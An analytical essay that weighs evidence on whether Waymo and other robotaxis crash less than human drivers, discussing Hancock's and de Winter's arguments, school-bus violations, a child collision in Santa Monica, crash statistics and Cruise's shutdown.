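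These figures help explain why robotaxis have a reputation for being rear-ended. Such collisions make up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers', so they stand out in a list of robotaxi crashes. Waymo's share is high because its cars have few crashes of other kinds. If Waymo's cars regularly surprised the drivers behind them, they should be rear-ended more often per mile than human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found no sign of that.

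Hancock's mechanism could still explain some of the difference between 91% and 40%. Waymo has nearly eliminated rear-end crashes caused by its own cars, while those that depend on the driver behind have fallen much less. Some of those drivers may have misread what the Waymo was about to do, but others may have been looking at their phones, as they might behind any car. Cyclists also rely on eye contact, but too few crashes have involved them to support a conclusion. Waymo's cars had three, 19% more per mile than human drivers, but the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times that rate.

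The clearest cases of Hancock's mechanism involve cars that brake for no apparent reason. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were injured. 快科技's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct the braking and that NHTSA later closed the case. It also describes about two dozen injuries in 2024 and 2025 to the safety drivers of Waymo and Zoox test cars, mostly sprains, back pain and whiplash from sudden braking or swerving. If a safety driver cannot anticipate such a manoeuvre, a motorcyclist behind the car is even less likely to.

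### School buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses is mostly a failure to follow rules. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, and following it doesn't involve eye contact or courtesy. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo passed a stopped bus. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Austin's school district counted 19 such incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company would comply.

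NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of the fault. Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It recalled 3,067 vehicles, having already updated their software in November.

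Hancock had complained that automated cars lack courtesy. In this case Waymo had programmed a kind of courtesy, and it took priority over a law that protects children. The fault partly resembles his mechanism, because the software misjudged its effect on another vehicle. But a human driver would not have needed to judge anything, because the bus was displaying an explicit signal to stop.

Incidents continued after the update. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the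 bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. The car initially responded better than those drivers, but the assistant's mistake led it to pass the bus too. A level 4 car can still depend on human judgement at a critical moment, even if it needs no driver on board.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports six violations in Atlanta as well as the 19 in Austin. It also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

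Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, argues that such failures should be compared fairly with those of human drivers, who illegally pass school buses by the thousands. He adds that a company can correct a mistake in thousands of cars at once, while a driver who passes a bus may never learn. This is an advantage, but the same process spread the fault through Waymo's fleet. An update can also change the cars' behavior overnight, which makes it harder for other people to learn.

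### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* (Defant, Santa Monica Daily Press, 2026) reports that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in the middle of a block in a school zone, at about 8:30 in the morning. Defant reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that her injuries were minor. Waymo said its simulation suggested a human driver would probably have hit her at a higher speed.

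Gibson and Crooks's original idea explains this crash better than Hancock's mechanism does, because nothing suggests that the girl misread the car or expected it to behave like a human driver. A double-parked SUV near a school shortens the field of safe travel even when the road looks empty, because a child may be behind it. A careful driver slows down before any child appears.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) concerns much the same question. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby, and said it would examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. Waymo's simulation addresses how well the car reacted once the girl was visible, but NHTSA is also asking about its speed beforehand. If the car had been doing 15 mph instead of 17, the same braking over the same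 distance would have stopped it before it reached her.

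## Whether automated cars crash less than people

In February 2018, six weeks before the Tempe crash, Hancock asked in The Conversation whether autonomous cars were safer than human drivers. He thought most comparisons had been uneven or unfair. He wanted researchers to count the crashes that each kind of driver avoids, and to compare people and machines driving in the same conditions. He understood why people hoped the cars would be safer. By the usual estimate, driver error plays some part in more than 90% of American crashes, and eliminating it would save as many lives in two years as the country lost in the Vietnam War.

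### The non-collision rate

Hancock argues that a crash count means little unless you know how many chances to crash the driver had. He calls the missing figure the non-collision rate. Estimating it is like working out how many people you didn't bump into in a corridor today, which depends on how many were there and how long you were walking. People soon forget such non-events, if they notice them at all.

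In 2020 Hancock estimated how reliably human drivers avoid collisions. He started from the 2018 death rate on American roads, 1.13 per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death in roughly 88 million miles. A driver covering 13,500 miles a year would need about 6,500 years to travel that far. He proposed a unit of non-collision equal to the space a vehicle occupies multiplied by the time it spends there, with a collision happening when two objects occupy the same unit. Measured this way, he wrote, human reliability must be well above 99.9999%, and arguably several orders of magnitude better.

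Hancock did not carry out the calculation, and the percentage depends on how finely the driving is divided. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the United States has about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. If each mile counts as one chance to crash, reliability is 99.9998%, which is below Hancock's 99.9999%. If each second at 30 mph counts as a chance, it rises to 99.999998%, because a mile takes 120 seconds. If each year of 13,500 miles counts, it drops to about 97%. A figure like 99.9999% therefore can't serve as a standard for machines until somebody specifies the unit.

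Counting the times a driver could have crashed but didn't does not change the comparison between people and machines when both have equal exposure. Suppose a human driver and an automated car each have a billion chances to crash, and the human crashes four times and the car once. The car crashes a quarter as often, and this would still be true if each had a trillion chances, although both non-collision rates would be closer to 100%. The number of chances matters only if one driver has more of them per mile than the other, as on a busy street compared with an empty motorway. Comparing the two on the same roads largely removes that difference.

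Dividing crashes by chances to crash could mislead, because drivers create some of their own danger. Someone who tailgates all the way to work has thousands of extra chances to crash, and nearly every time he doesn't. His non-collision rate could look better than that of a driver who keeps her distance, even though he crashes more often per mile.

Hancock concludes that the grand claims about safety will be hard to fulfil because people already drive reliably. That is doubtful, since a machine could still halve the death rate, and even a low rate adds up to many deaths over trillions of miles. Defant cites 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024. But deaths are so rare per mile that an improvement is hard to prove.

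### How many miles would prove it

Suppose automated cars kill people at the same rate as human drivers, 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the probability of driving *m* million miles without one is e^(−0.0113*m*), which falls to 5% at about 265 million miles. Driving that far without a death would be evidence, at 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate was below the human one. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 420 million miles for the same confidence.

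Robert (2019), in *Are Automated Vehicles Safer than Manually Driven Cars?*, cited a 2016 estimate from the research organisation RAND that gathering enough data would take roughly ten years. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But it doesn't list deaths separately, and says it has not driven enough miles in the areas where it operates to run a statistical test on deaths.

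The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo, because it includes motorways and country roads. In the insurance institute's study, Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in and around four of Waymo's cities, excluding motorways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is a closer benchmark. It is higher than the national rate of 1.13 partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At this rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo could show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had no more than one.

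### The evidence on crashes and injuries

Less serious crashes are now common enough to compare, but only for Waymo, the one company that publishes its mileage. Waymo's own researchers have produced the most detailed comparisons. In a peer-reviewed article in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano and colleagues examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than among human drivers, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports. Waymo now applies the same method to its latest mileage on a public website, which covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For the human benchmark, the researchers use police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's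 cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because people fail to report about a third of injury crashes. They don't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead, in a study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. They compared liability claims over about 25 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. They also separately compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. This addresses the objection that a new robotaxi will naturally do better than a 15-year-old car without automatic braking.

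The insurance institute's study is the most independent of the three, although Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies. It was still a preprint in July 2026, and it relies on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would have reported. When they were unsure, they counted the crash against the automated car.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo's rate against the human rate |
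|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, all cars | 25 million | Property damage 88% lower, bodily injury 92% lower |
| Insurance claims, newer cars | 25 million | Property damage 86% lower, bodily injury 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crashes 68% lower, injury crashes 81% lower |
| Waymo's website | 271.3 million | Injury crashes 82% lower, airbag deployments 82% lower, serious injury or death 95% lower |

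Waymo's 95% figure implies about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues' 68% figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes, and the true reduction could be from 60% to 75%. Chance can't explain differences this large. If they are misleading, the problem must be how the researchers matched human drivers with automated cars, which is what Hancock said to examine.

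### Are the conditions the same?

The results for San Francisco depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo reports on its website that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers, its best result in any city. Teoh and colleagues put the reduction at about 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for all police-reportable crashes. The estimates differ mainly because they use very different crash rates for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for some of the gap, and geography probably explains much of the rest. Waymo gives extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes count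 as reportable may also have affected the 35% figure.

Waymo's benchmark is closer to what Hancock asked for, but Waymo built it and has the most to gain from the result. The institute's benchmark is cruder but more independent. Both indicate that Waymo's cars are safer, though they differ on how much.

Neither comparison fully matches the conditions in which Waymo's cars and people drive. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may spend more of their time on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. The researchers had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this. Waymo hasn't adjusted for time of day, though human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

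Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, when there is nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify federal crash reports from every robotaxi operator. Among the more serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang excluded empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. This weakens the injury comparisons, but it can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

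Another objection is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which Streetsblog USA calls a "way too low" bar. In 2018 Hancock doubted that machines could match "an attentive human driver" in ambiguous situations. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. The average is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because they will replace bad drivers as well as good ones. A careful, sober driver can learn much less from it about whether she would be safer riding in a Waymo.

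### Where the evidence stops

Hancock complained in 2018 that much of the data on self-driving cars came from multi-lane highways in good weather, where staying in lane is most of the task. Waymo's comparisons now cover city streets, with their junctions and pedestrians, and leave out motorways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. This makes the evidence stronger than he could have expected. His point about weather still holds, since Waymo says none of its cities gets appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the results don't extend to the dirt roads and snowy slopes in his essay.

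Waymo's results don't extend to other companies' cars either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. No robotaxi company would put passengers in a car that performed like this, but the result shows that a level 4 label is little evidence of safety. The question in Hancock's title can be answered for Waymo on the streets where it operates, but not for automated cars in general.

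### De Winter's charge

In his commentary on *Some pitfalls*, de Winter divided crashes into those that automation prevents and those that it causes. He accused Hancock of dwelling on the crashes it causes without mentioning the benefits. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, mostly through human error, and de Winter thought automation might be the only viable way to prevent many of those deaths. He warned that negative claims from human-factors researchers could stifle innovation and so harm public health.

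The criticism fits that article better than it fits Hancock's work as a whole. His 2018 essay opens with the lives that automation might save, and in 2020 he called any absolute reduction in collisions morally laudable. De Winter also concludes too quickly from human error that the driver should be removed. A machine that replaces a driver makes errors of its own, so the share of crashes that people cause does not show how many would remain. De Winter's best example of a proven benefit was automatic emergency braking, which leaves the driver in charge.

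In 2019, neither Hancock nor De Winter had the data to determine how large the benefits were. De Winter's case is much stronger now. If Waymo's cars are as safe as the comparisons suggest, using them in place of average drivers in those cities reduces injuries, and warnings that delay them do harm. Such warnings prevent injuries when they delay a car that drives worse than a human, as Autoware.Universe did. De Winter did not estimate how much delay researchers' warnings cause, and Waymo's growth suggests that Hancock's warnings have caused little delay.

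Hancock anticipated the argument from overall benefit. He wrote that a marginal improvement in the whole system would be little comfort to a victim's family, and that society should not be expected to act rationally. De Winter agreed about how people react, but said that researchers shouldn't reinforce the irrationality. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, so neither they nor their families can speak up for automation. This explains why grief carries more weight in public than statistics do, but it doesn't give a regulator a reason to choose a policy that leaves more victims.

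The neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) makes a similar complaint about the public in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when some Waymos stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic. The incident made the news although nobody was hurt, while the 115 or so American road deaths on an average day did not. He blames this double standard on drivers' belief that they are better than average, so they compare machines with an idealised version of themselves.

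Hancock's praise of human drivers may encourage that belief, but he asks for a fair comparison, not perfect machines. So does Defant, who calls the human driver "the control group". They differ mainly in what they expect the comparison to show. Slotkin also plays down a problem in his own example. The cars stopped because they sent remote staff requests for confirmation faster than the staff could answer. Human drivers don't depend on a shared office in this way, and a crash rate per mile doesn't measure the risk of a failure that halts many cars at once.

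### The forecast of a temporary rise

Hancock ended his 2018 essay by forecasting, based on aviation, a temporary rise in crashes. He feared that the rise would alarm the public, then politicians, and finally manufacturers, who might abandon the technology. In 2020 he added that people would need to distinguish such early problems from fundamental flaws.

Waymo's record doesn't show the forecast rise in crashes. Its rate of police-reportable crashes was 1.75 per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024, compared with about 4 for human drivers in both years. The fall between the two years could be due to chance. Almost nothing can be learned from the figures for 2021 and 2022, because Waymo drove under a million driverless miles in those years combined and had one such crash. National statistics can't be used to test the forecast either, because Waymo accounts for too little of the country's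 traffic. In March 2026 it was driving just over 4 million miles a week, less than a hundredth of one percent of the American total.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, might have fitted the forecast better. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving its driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023, when it was operating mainly in San Francisco. They thought the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor in nine. But without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether its crash rate was rising or its cars were driving more.

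Hancock's fear about manufacturers still came true at Cruise. In October 2023 another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and the programme later shut down. Teoh and colleagues say this crash and the one in Tempe were enough to damage public confidence and end such programmes. Hancock had expected a rising crash rate to cause the alarm, but at Cruise a single crash caused it. Cruise made matters worse by failing to report the crash fully to NHTSA, and it later had to accept a consent order.

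Other companies kept expanding. According to eWeek, Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and Amazon's Zoox has opened a service in Las Vegas. Waymo added about 51 million driverless miles between its March and June 2026 totals, slightly more than it drove from 2021 through 2024.
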